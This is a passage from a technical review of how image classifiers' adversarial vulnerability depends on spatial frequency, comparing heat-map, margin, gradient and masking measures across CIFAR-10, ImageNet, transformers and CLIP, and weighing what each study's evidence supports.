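If the norm covered all three channels together, the changes in pixel value would be smaller by a factor of √3, but the waves would still be plainly visible. The CIFAR-10 wave's l2 norm is about 14 times the common adversarial limit of 0.5, and its crest is more than five times the l-infinity limit of 8/255. A heat map at these sizes therefore shows the effect of a large, visible disturbance.

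A photograph's own waves get fainter as frequency rises, so an added wave of fixed size is stronger relative to them at high frequencies. Suppose the pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of 0.2 and power falls as 1/f². A wave of one cycle in the photograph then has a typical l2 norm of about 2 per channel, and a wave of 15 cycles has about 0.13. The added wave is twice as strong as the photograph's own wave at one cycle, but 30 times as strong at 15 cycles. At one cycle it resembles a shadow across the scene, which is common in training images, whereas at 15 cycles it resembles nothing in the training data. This difference probably explains some of the robustness at the lowest frequencies.

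With a wave of norm 40 on ImageNet, the error rate is at least 95% over a large area of the map, so the map no longer distinguishes between the frequencies in that area. Because r is random, the wave will often push an image away from the nearest decision boundary. A low error rate therefore means that a wave does little harm on average, but an attacker who chooses the sign, shifts the crests or combines several waves may still succeed at the same frequencies.

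These maps also differ in layout. Yin and colleagues put the lowest frequency at the centre, while Tsuzuku and Sato put the highest there, so a bright centre means opposite things in the two papers.

### The spectrum of an adversarial perturbation

Researchers can also let an ordinary attack use any frequency and look at which ones it uses. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image and kept the images X′ that the network then misclassified. They subtracted the original X from each and averaged the strength of every wave in the difference:

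E[ |F(X′ − X)(i, j)| ].

For a standardly trained network, they write that the perturbations are more concentrated in the high frequencies than natural images are, but the plot's caption describes them as "uniformly distributed across frequency components". Both can be true, because a flat spectrum, like that of Gaussian noise, has a larger share of its power in high frequencies than a photograph does. About 80% of the coefficients in a 32 × 32 image lie above 8 cycles, so a flat spectrum has most of its power in fine detail. The plot therefore gives no sign that PGD puts more power into any single high-frequency wave than into a low-frequency one.

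Perturbations from other attacks and networks have different spectra. Tsuzuku and Sato found that perturbations from the fast gradient sign method had most of their strength at the frequencies where their heat maps showed the network to be sensitive. Those frequencies varied with the dataset and the architecture, and were not always high. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that adversarial and natural images differ mainly in the middle and high frequencies.

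Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, because they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. Against a linear classifier, for example, an l2 attack produces a perturbation with the same spectrum as the gradient, whereas the sign step of an l-infinity attack changes the spectrum. The spectrum also does not show which frequencies the attack needed. A PGD perturbation may have a tenth of its strength in a band that contributes nothing to the error, or none in a band where another attack would have succeeded.

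### Attacks confined to a band

To test whether a band is sufficient for an attack, a researcher can forbid the attack from using any other. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, modify PGD for this purpose. At each step they compute the gradient of the loss, transform it with the DCT, set every coefficient outside the band to zero and transform back:

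g = D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇ₓL) ).

Here D is the DCT, M is a mask with ones inside the band and zeros outside, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The attack then takes a step of length α, which is α · g/‖g‖ with an l2 limit and α · sign(g) with an l-infinity limit. Lower accuracy under the attack indicates that the network is more vulnerable in that band. Attacks on standardly trained networks are most effective in high-frequency bands on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet.

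An l2 step only rescales g, so it stays inside the band, but an l-infinity step takes the sign of g, which turns smooth waves into square ones and adds frequencies outside the band. For example, a wave that completes four cycles across a row of 32 pixels becomes a repeating pattern of four light pixels followed by four dark ones. This pattern has 85% of its power at four cycles and the other 15% at twelve. An attack meant to be confined to low frequencies therefore also adds a fairly fine wave.

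The leak is large enough to matter. If an attack changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, 15% of its power corresponds to an l2 size of 0.67, more than the whole l2 limit of 0.5 in many experiments. The leaked part is less harmful than an attack of the same size would be, because its shape comes from the low-frequency gradient and not from the network's weak points at high frequencies. But the leak still makes it hard to attribute an l-infinity result for a low band to that band alone. Maiya and colleagues use l-infinity limits in most of their experiments. They acknowledge the problem but keep the sign step so that their method remains compatible with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that doesn't rely on a hand-picked step size.

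Clipping the perturbed image to valid pixel values can leak power in the same way, even with an l2 limit. The effect is largest in images with many pixels that are nearly black or white.

### Margins along DCT subspaces

An attack with a fixed limit either succeeds or fails on each image, and if it succeeds, a much smaller perturbation might also have worked. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the smallest one. They define the margin of an image x in a set of directions S as

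min ‖δ‖₂, over all δ in S for which F(x + δ) ≠ F(x),

where F(x) is the network's answer. A small margin means that a decision boundary lies close to the image in those directions.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large network, so they used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a short route to the boundary. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image and calculates the shortest step to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation. It takes the step and repeats the calculation until the answer changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues restricted every step to S. For a linear classifier with two classes and a score w · x, the margin has an exact formula:

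margin = |w · x| / ‖P_S w‖,

where P_S w is the part of the weight vector w that lies in S. The margin is small if the classifier gives the directions in S a lot of weight.

Each S was a square block of DCT waves, and the blocks ran along the diagonal of the coefficient grid from low to high frequency. On CIFAR-10, each block had 8 × 8 waves. The first block covered frequencies up to 3.5 cycles along each side of the image, and the last covered 12 to 15.5. On ImageNet, each block had 16 × 16 waves. The first covered frequencies up to 7.5 cycles, and the last covered 104 to 111.5. Margins are comparable across blocks within a dataset because each block had the same number of waves.

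On MNIST and ImageNet, networks with standard training had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were nearly equal at all frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the MNIST and ImageNet networks mainly use low-frequency features, while the CIFAR-10 networks use features at all frequencies.

They checked the link between margins and features on artificial data, where they knew which direction carried the label. Each example had 100 dimensions, one informative and 99 filled with noise. A trained network's median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it, and 27.9 in a random three-dimensional subspace that could overlap with it. The margin was thus much smaller along the feature the network used, but even a slight overlap with that feature reduced it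 considerably.

The same overlap could hide a real difference between frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the DCT waves with a random set of perpendicular directions, the margins were about equal in every subspace, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Equal margins across frequency bands can therefore mean either that the network uses features in all the bands or that the bands do not align with its features. The first explanation is better supported for CIFAR-10, because a network trained on low-passed images had large margins at high frequencies. The small margins found there after training on the original images had therefore depended on the high-frequency content of those images.

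A frequency band can have a large margin and still contain class information. The MNIST networks had large margins at high frequencies, yet a network trained on MNIST images without their low frequencies classified 98.7% of similarly filtered test images correctly. The ordinary networks did not rely on that high-frequency information. DeepFool gives only an upper limit on each margin, because it may miss a shorter path to the decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues allowed pixel values outside the valid range because they wanted to measure the distance to the boundary, not produce a realistic image.

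### Fourier sensitivity from the gradient

The measures described so far require many perturbed images or a search. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) uses only one gradient per image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the effect on the loss of a very small change to each pixel. The Fourier transform of this gradient, scaled to preserve Euclidean length, gives the effect of a very small change to each wave. This follows from the chain rule, so it holds for any network that has a gradient.

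Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradient over the three colour channels and transform it. They square the magnitude of each coefficient to get its power P(u, v), and add up the power in a ring of coefficients at a distance of about k cycles from zero. Dividing by the total gives

P_k = Σ_{ring k} P(u, v) / Σ_{all rings} P(u, v),

with the zero-frequency coefficient left out. The network's Fourier sensitivity is the list of these shares, averaged over 1,000 validation images.

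ImageNet networks with standard training were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle frequencies for most designs. CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies and SVHN networks to low ones. When Krishnamachari and colleagues added single waves to the test images, the CIFAR-10 network made most errors at medium to high frequencies and the SVHN network at low to medium ones. The gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes, therefore roughly agreed with the results for larger perturbations. The spectra of PGD perturbations also resembled the sensitivity profiles, but this is not independent confirmation because PGD follows the gradient.

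Because the shares always add up to one, they don't measure overall robustness. Halving a network's response to every wave would make it more robust to small perturbations but leave its profile unchanged. Averaging the colour channels also hides some sensitivity to colour differences. If raising the red values increases the loss as much as raising the green values lowers it, the two effects cancel in the average, even though a wave that shifts red and green in opposite directions could fool the network.

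Summing sensitivity over rings also distorts the profile, because a ring at k cycles contains roughly 2πk coefficients. A network equally sensitive to every wave would therefore have a profile that rises with frequency until the rings reach the edge of the coefficient grid. The high-frequency peak for CIFAR-10 describes the band as a whole, and the sensitivity per wave must be less tilted toward high frequencies than the plot suggests. The ring totals are still informative, because an attacker who can use every wave in a ring benefits from having more of them.

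### Critical band masking in people and networks

The measures above apply only to networks. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) adapts critical band masking, a test from the study of hearing and vision, to compare networks with people. The test relies on the idea that noise disrupts recognition most at the frequencies an observer uses. The range of frequencies at which noise impairs recognition is the observer's *channel*.

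Subramanian and colleagues took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as bear, bicycle and clock. They converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20%, so that they could add strong noise without exceeding the range of pixel values. The noise filled one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (the highest frequency was twice the lowest), with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Its standard deviation was 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, and some images had no noise. Fourteen people recruited online and 76 trained networks sorted the images into the 16 categories.

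For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which an observer's accuracy fell to 50%. They converted it to a sensitivity score of 4 if the weakest noise was enough, down to 0 if even the strongest was not. Then they fitted a bell curve to the seven scores,

f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where x is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles. The height A gives the peak sensitivity and μ the centre of the channel. The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height, 2σ√(ln 4) octaves.

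The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred at about 40 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found similar widths for recognizing letters and striped patterns, so Subramanian and colleagues call the one-octave channel a canonical feature of human object recognition. The networks' channels were between 2.30 and 5.98 octaves wide, which the researchers summarize as two to four times the human width. An ordinary 50-layer network's channel was centred at 39 cycles, close to the human centre, but was 4.0 octaves wide. Its sensitivity was at least half its peak from about 10 cycles up to the highest frequencies in the image. Networks are therefore misled by noise that people can ignore, both coarser and finer than the detail people rely on.

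People and networks clearly differ, but the exact ratio is uncertain. The 1.00-octave figure comes from pooling the 14 people's answers before fitting the curve. Fitting each person separately and averaging the widths gives 1.43 octaves (standard deviation 0.54). The pooled curve is also well above zero at only two of the seven bands, those centred at 28 and 56 cycles, so very few measurements determine its width. Because the bands are an octave wide, the test could hardly detect a much narrower channel. The noise strengths are also coarse, each double the one before. In the supplement, several different networks have exactly the same fitted curve.

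#### Shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues next compared the channels with two other differences between people and networks. The first is shape bias, the fraction of images that an observer classifies by shape when each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People scored 0.99, and most of the networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%.

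Subramanian and colleagues also measured adversarial robustness, as accuracy under a PGD attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.1. Across all 76 networks, channel width did not predict robustness. Among adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties accounted for 66% of the variance in robustness. The more robust networks had wider channels and higher peak sensitivity, the opposite of what a comparison with people would suggest. These networks shared one 50-layer design and differed in the strength of their adversarial training, so they conclude that the training widened the channel.

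The 66% is weak evidence because the series contained only ten networks, including one with no adversarial training. With so few networks, three unrelated random quantities would on average account for a third of the variance. Subramanian and colleagues report that bandwidth and peak sensitivity each correlated significantly with robustness after correction for multiple tests. But the limit of 0.1 is more than six times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and the correlation with bandwidth disappeared at the usual limit. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which even mild adversarial training protects against the weaker attack, so the networks barely differ in robustness.

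Their paper is also inconsistent about which networks it includes. According to the main text, the network trained with an l2 limit of 1 has the widest channel, at 5.98 octaves. But the supplement lists that network, and those trained with limits of 3 and 5, among 12 that they could not test because accuracy was below 50% even without noise. The channel widths implied by the supplement's fitted curves do not increase steadily with the limit either. They are 4.5 octaves without adversarial training, 3.9 with a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, and 6.4 with a limit of 0.25.

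Another difficulty is that the threshold is an absolute accuracy of 50%. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, so less noise in any band brings a network down to 50%, and this alone can make its channel look wider. In the supplement, Subramanian and colleagues propose measuring accuracy relative to each network's noise-free score. They tried this on a fraction of the networks and report very similar channels.

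They suggest that narrowing a network's channel to the human width might make the network more robust. Their correlations do not establish this, and the paper reports that the channels of adversarially trained networks became wider as the networks became more robust.

### Why the ImageNet results seem to conflict

On ImageNet, the heat map of Yin and colleagues shows high sensitivity at all but the lowest frequencies, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the smallest margins at the lowest frequencies. Both groups tested the same 50-layer architecture with standard training, so the architecture does not explain the difference.

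Much of the conflict between the heat maps and the margins comes from the different ranges of frequencies they cover. The heat map for waves of size 15.7 extends only to 31 cycles along each axis, out of a possible 112, which is the range covered by the first four of the 14 margin blocks. Most of what looks like high frequency on the map is therefore fairly low frequency in the margin experiment. Yin and colleagues plotted the full spectrum only for waves of size 40. In that plot, the region with at least 95% error surrounds the centre, where the low frequencies are. Tsuzuku and Sato also found ImageNet networks relatively robust to high-frequency waves. Over the full spectrum, then, the heat maps and margins are broadly consistent, with these networks most fragile below the highest frequencies.

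They still differ over the lowest few cycles, where a fixed wave does little harm but a search finds small perturbations that change the answer. One reason is that a photograph's own waves are much stronger at low frequencies, so the fixed wave is relatively weaker there. Under the assumptions of the CIFAR-10 calculation above, a wave of size 15.7 is only 1.4 times as strong as an ImageNet photograph's own one-cycle wave, but 44 times as strong as its 31-cycle wave. A network trained on many unevenly lit photographs should tolerate one more broad gradient of brightness.

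The other reason is that DeepFool adapts the perturbation to the image, whereas the heat map test adds one wave with a random sign. DeepFool can combine all 256 waves of a block and set the strength and sign of each. If a linear classifier gives equal weight to all 256, then by the margin formula the best combination needs only a sixteenth of the l2 size that a single wave needs, even if that wave has the right sign. A block can therefore have a small margin even though no single wave in it does much damage. Yin and colleagues wrote that anyone who searched for errors at low frequencies should find them easily.

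The advantage of combining waves is the same for every block of 256, so it cannot explain why the lowest block has the smallest margin. The best available explanation, from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, is that the network's decision boundaries follow its features, which on ImageNet are mostly coarse. The high accuracy of networks trained on low-passed ImageNet images fits this. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by running both measures on one network with identical bands and a range of perturbation sizes.

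The middle-frequency peak that Krishnamachari and colleagues found on ImageNet is also compatible with small margins at low frequencies. They total the squared gradient over rings that contain more waves at higher frequencies, whereas the blocks used to measure margins all contain the same number of waves. If the squared gradient per wave were highest at the lowest frequency and halved every 20 cycles, the ring totals would still peak at about 29 cycles.

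The margin is the most relevant of these measures for adversarial robustness, because an attacker can choose the perturbation. Heat maps and masking noise are better guides to how well a network will handle non-adversarial disturbances.

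## What determines the frequencies a network relies on

On MNIST and ImageNet, ordinary networks have their smallest margins at low frequencies, while on CIFAR-10 the margins are nearly equal at all frequencies. The cause could be the images, the network's design, or how training selects one of the many solutions that fit the data. The images are the best-supported cause, because changing them alone can reverse the pattern. Design matters too, since networks built from small convolutional filters respond more to high frequencies than other designs do.

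### Swapping low and high frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on images with reversed spectra. They took the discrete cosine transform of each image, flipped the grid of coefficients horizontally and vertically, and transformed it back, so that low frequencies received the coefficients of high frequencies and vice versa. This loses no information, because a second flip restores the original image. They then measured the networks' margins from low to high frequencies, as they had for networks trained on ordinary images.

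On MNIST and ImageNet the margins swapped too, becoming small at high frequencies and large at low ones. They changed little on CIFAR-10, where they had already been nearly equal. Since the architecture stayed the same, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the data cause the pattern. They also found similar margins in several convolutional architectures trained on the same dataset.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, flipped images |
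|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

Each figure is for a network trained and tested on the same kind of image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on one kind did no better than chance on the other kind.

The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones. Flipping the grid only rearranges the coefficients, so the Euclidean distance between any two images stays the same. A learning method that treated all directions in image space alike would therefore produce exactly mirrored margins and equal accuracy. Convolutional networks, however, lost eight points of accuracy on ImageNet. Part of that loss may come from training, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped the flipped ImageNet run after 68 of 90 epochs and did not tune its settings. The rest probably comes from the architecture,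 because small filters suit images in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

In photographs, the low frequencies are strong and also carry most of the usable class information. Flipping the spectrum moves both properties together, so the experiment does not show which one the margins depend on.

### Removing high frequencies partway through training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also took a CIFAR-10 network that had already learned to use high frequencies and trained it further on low-passed images. It developed large margins at high frequencies, like the network trained on such images from the start. After low-pass training, 95% of test images had a margin above 5.05 in the highest block of frequencies, about ten times the common l2 limit of 0.5.

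A longer experiment showed that the change is reversible. They trained a network on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10 together, one with only low frequencies and one with only high frequencies, and then removed and restored the high-frequency copy:

| Stage of training | Low-passed test images | High-passed test images |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| 30 more epochs, low-passed copy only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
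| 30 more epochs, both copies | 86.1% | 59.11% |

In the second stage the network lost its high-frequency boundaries completely, although they had barely reduced its accuracy on low-passed images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that a decision boundary lasts only as long as the training images contain the features that support it.

If a linear classifier had a separate weight for each wave, error gradients alone would not make it forget in this way, because a wave missing from the images produces no gradient for its weight. The forgetting could instead come from weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights the training images no longer reinforce. It could also come from the use of small filters, which respond to many frequencies at once, so adjusting them for low frequencies changes their response to high ones. The experiment does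 not distinguish between these two explanations.

### CIFAR-10 compared with larger datasets

Maiya and colleagues argue that the common view of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise wrongly generalizes from CIFAR-10. Blurring and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail, had shown early promise as defences, but mostly on that dataset. The researchers compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images.

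Their main measure is the *perturbation gradient*. While PGD attacks an image, they calculate how strongly the network's highest class score responds to a small change in each pixel of the perturbation. They transform this gradient with the DCT and average it over the validation images. On CIFAR-10 the gradient was strongest toward high frequencies, but on the other two datasets it was strongest at low to middle frequencies. The results were similar for a second architecture and for l2 attacks. Attacks confined to one frequency at a time showed the same difference between datasets.

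They also tested how much networks depend on each frequency band during training. They divided the spectrum into four bands, trained networks on images missing a random share of the frequencies in one band, and tested them on complete images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

These losses are hard to compare because the tasks have 10, 200 and 1,000 classes, and losing information probably reduces accuracy more when there are more classes to confuse. The results for the highest band are more informative, because deleting nearly all of it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 but had little or no effect on Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet, the harder tasks.

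Image size is another possible explanation. Maiya and colleagues number the frequencies from 0 to 63 on every dataset, so the same number corresponds to more cycles per image when the image is larger. A band that ends at 8 cycles in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image ends at 56 cycles in a 224-pixel ImageNet image. Most of the "low" frequencies on ImageNet are therefore too fine for a CIFAR-10 image to contain.

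To test this, they shrank the ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images, trained new networks on them and recalculated the perturbation gradients. They report the same behaviour at the smaller sizes. If so, the spectrum of photographs is also an unlikely explanation, because photographs have similar statistics at every magnification. A shrunken ImageNet image should therefore have roughly the same spectrum, relative to its pixel grid, as a CIFAR-10 image. The most likely remaining source of the difference is the classes and the details that distinguish them.

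However, the control is limited because Maiya and colleagues present it as heat maps without numbers, and it covers only gradients, not attacks. MNIST and SVHN give better evidence that small images are not the cause. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and SVHN images are 32, yet networks trained on either dataset are most sensitive to low frequencies, according to the margins on MNIST and the gradients that Krishnamachari and colleagues measured on SVHN. CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to other datasets, but nobody has identified which property of its classes makes high frequencies so useful.

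### The bias of linear convolutional networks

A large network can fit its training data in many ways. The training algorithm's tendency to find some of these solutions rather than others is called its *implicit bias*. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) derives this bias exactly for a simplified kind of network.

A linear network has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so its score is a weighted sum of the inputs, β · x. A convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every unit is joined to every unit in the next layer, can both produce any weight vector β, but gradient descent leads them to different ones.

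Because convolution only rescales and shifts each wave, the total weight on wave k in a convolutional network with L layers has the magnitude

|β̂(k)| = |ŵ₁(k)| · |ŵ₂(k)| · … · |ŵ_L(k)|,

where the hat marks a Fourier transform and w₁ to w_L are the weights of the layers. To reach a product of size b, the layers need squared weights that sum to at least L · b^(2/L). As L grows, this cost rises less and less steeply with b, so one large weight becomes cheaper than several moderate ones.

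Gunasekar and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches a solution of the problem

minimize Σ |β̂(k)|^(2/L), subject to yₙ(β · xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example n,

or at least a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. A made-up example shows the effect of depth. It compares a classifier that uses one wave with a weight of 1 to a classifier that uses four waves with weights of 0.5. Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1.

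| Layers L | Penalty, one wave | Penalty, four waves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.83 |

Deeper convolutional networks favour solutions that use few frequencies. Fully connected linear networks minimize the Euclidean length of β at any depth, so they have no such preference.

The penalty treats every frequency alike, but the waves a network can use with little penalty depend on the images. If a wave is strong in the images and differs between the classes, a small weight on it is enough to separate the classes. For photographs, this favours low frequencies.

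The proof assumes one-dimensional inputs, two classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, an exponential loss that training drives to zero, and weights that converge to a fixed direction. It also assumes filters as wide as the input. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that the narrower filters common in practice can change the bias.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) applies the theorem to adversarial robustness. If an attacker can change every wave by up to ε, the score can fall by at most ε · Σ |β̂(k)|. A two-layer linear convolutional network minimizes exactly this sum, so ordinary training makes it as robust to this attack as a linear classifier can be. The guarantee does not extend to the usual limits on pixel values or Euclidean length. For l2 attacks, the fully connected linear network is as robust as possible, because the worst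 drop in its score is ε times the Euclidean length of β. Architecture can therefore determine which type of perturbation a network resists, even when it does not change what the network can represent.

### Deriving sensitivity from image statistics

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, derive a network's sensitivity to each wave from the statistics of its training images. They study weight decay instead of the implicit bias of gradient descent. In linear convolutional networks with full-width filters, weight decay leads to the same kind of penalty with the exponent 2/L, and their proof covers colour channels and more than two classes.

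The case of one layer has a simple formula. Let τ be the variance of the training images along one wave, λ the strength of the weight decay and v₀ the weight that the wave would receive without it. If the strengths of different waves are uncorrelated, the weight becomes

v = v₀ · τ / (τ + λ).

Weight decay therefore shrinks the weights of faint waves the most. For example, suppose τ is 1 for a wave of one cycle and falls as 1/f², and λ is 0.01. The one-cycle wave then keeps 99% of its weight, and a 16-cycle wave keeps 28%. If λ is 0.1, they keep 91% and 4%. Godfrey and colleagues use this effect to explain why attacks at low frequencies work well against networks trained on photographs.

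That conclusion does not follow from the formula alone, because v₀ also depends on frequency. In the toy calculation at the start of this report, fitting each coefficient separately by least squares without weight decay gives the strong coefficient a weight of 0.05 and the faint one a weight of 1.6. With λ at 0.1, the faint coefficient's weight falls to 1.2, still 24 times that of the strong one. A faint wave that predicts the class well can therefore keep a large weight. This may be why a network trained on CIFAR-10 still uses high frequencies even though they are faint.

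Godfrey and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on nonlinear networks. Sensitivity should follow the spectrum of the training images, and should follow it more closely in deeper networks and under stronger weight decay. They measured sensitivity at each frequency as the average size of the gradient along waves of that frequency. They used CIFAR-10 and ten easily classified ImageNet classes, with and without the lowest frequencies.

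All three predictions held for networks with full-width filters and simple nonlinear steps. In networks of the VGG family, which use small filters, removing the low frequencies from the training images clearly changed their sensitivity, but depth had a less clear effect. In residual networks, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers, the predictions about depth and weight decay failed. Stronger weight decay even seemed to shift their sensitivity toward high frequencies.

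The first prediction was only roughly correct. Networks trained on images without low frequencies were predicted to be almost insensitive to those frequencies, but they remained sensitive to the very lowest ones. Godfrey and colleagues suspect this is due to nonlinear steps, small filters and pooling (layers that shrink the image), which the theory doesn't include.

The training objective can also override the image statistics. Godfrey and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images with a spectrum like that of photographs, using a contrastive objective, which rewards a network for giving matching images similar outputs while spreading the outputs of all images evenly over a sphere. The networks' sensitivity rose with frequency. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that strong low-frequency waves would otherwise dominate the outputs, so the network has to amplify faint high-frequency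 waves to spread the outputs evenly.

The CIFAR-10 results of Godfrey and colleagues also differ from some earlier ones. They found that the sensitivity of VGG networks generally fell with frequency, whereas Krishnamachari and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies. Some of the difference arises because Krishnamachari and colleagues used ring totals, which favour high frequencies, while Godfrey and colleagues averaged over the waves in each ring. The heat maps of Maiya and colleagues show each frequency separately and still point to high frequencies on CIFAR-10. However, these maps come from images under attack, while Godfrey and colleagues used unperturbed images, and nobody has tested whether this accounts for the rest of the disagreement.

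### Small filters and high frequencies

Most convolutional networks use filters only a few pixels wide, which neither of these theories covers. In 2020, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* proposed that small filters are a cause of high-frequency fragility. Caro, Ju and colleagues published the work in 2024 as *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*.

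Caro and colleagues base their explanation on the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels in a row smooths the image but still passes a third of the amplitude of a pattern that alternates at every pixel, while an average over eleven pixels passes only an eleventh. They prove that in linear convolutional networks, smaller filters shift the network's overall weights toward high frequencies. They propose that the same happens in nonlinear networks if the high frequencies are useful for the task.

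They compared three network designs on five datasets of small images: one with full-width convolutional filters, one with small convolutional filters, and a *locally connected* network, whose filters were also small but differed at each position instead of being shared. For each network, they calculated the half-power frequency, below which half the power of a spectrum lies, for both its gradients and PGD perturbations.

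On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the networks with small shared filters had higher half-power frequencies than those with full-width filters. The pattern was different on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information. Locally connected networks had less high-frequency power than convolutional networks with windows of the same size, so filter sharing also matters. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the high-frequency share fell steadily as the filters grew from 3 to 32 pixels, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. These networks all learned from the same images, so the difference must come from their design.

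Caro and colleagues also hid a clue in the images. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own random pattern, confined it to low, medium or high frequencies, and added it to both the training and test images of that class. The results for three-layer linear networks were:

| Design | No pattern | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width shared filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
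| Small windows, separate filters | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small shared filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

Only the network with small shared filters made full use of the medium- and high-frequency patterns. Its one-layer version reached only 53.6% with the high-frequency pattern, so depth also mattered. Caro and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the bias extends to nonlinear networks, but the results they report are for linear networks.

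The table also suggests that small shared filters let a network use a wider range of frequencies, as the uncertainty principle predicts. The network with these filters found the low-frequency pattern as easily as the high-frequency one, so "a bias toward high frequencies" seems a slightly misleading description. This fits the results on datasets: small filters make it easier for a network to use fine detail, but whether it does so depends on whether the detail helps to distinguish the classes.

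### Vision transformers

Vision transformers use attention to weigh how relevant each patch of an image is to every other patch. Caro and colleagues compared the PGD perturbations of several families of ImageNet networks. Perturbations against convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequencies and those against transformers the lowest. Hybrids of the two, and networks that use neither convolution nor attention, fell in between. Transformers with patches 32 pixels wide had lower half-power frequencies than those with 16- or 8-pixel patches, in line with the results for filter size. However, the networks were ready-made, and such networks often differ in training data and augmentation as well as architecture.

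*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The researchers attacked each image with no restriction on frequency. They then passed the original and adversarial images through a low-pass filter and measured accuracy as they let more frequencies through.

For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the filtered adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the filter let through higher frequencies. At low frequencies, accuracy was nearly the same on the adversarial and original images. For transformers, the two accuracies already differed by 10 to 20 points at low frequencies, and accuracy on the adversarial images began to fall sooner. The researchers conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies,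 while attacks on transformers work through low and middle ones.

A further test on an ordinary convolutional network combined the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the original, and the reverse. Here too, the middle and high frequencies caused most of the errors. This is stronger evidence than filtering provides, because the combined images keep their fine detail.

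The comparison between architectures is less reliable. Heavy low-pass filtering makes ordinary convolutional networks misclassify even unperturbed images, so at low frequencies an attack can't reduce their accuracy much further. If transformers classify blurred images more accurately, their gap between clean and attacked accuracy would appear at lower frequencies for that reason alone.

### CLIP and vision-language models

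CLIP is trained on captioned images, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that versions of CLIP built on vision transformers are most vulnerable at middle and high frequencies. When they removed these frequencies, CLIP's internal representation changed gradually for ordinary images but abruptly for adversarial ones, even when the perturbation was as small as 1/255.

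They also ran PGD within separate frequency bands and measured how far each attack shifted the representation. Low-frequency attacks had little effect, especially at limits below 4/255. A low-frequency attack needed about 16/255 to match a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and at that size it left visible wavy marks on the image. In every model they tested, about 90% of the gradient's energy lay in the middle and high frequencies.

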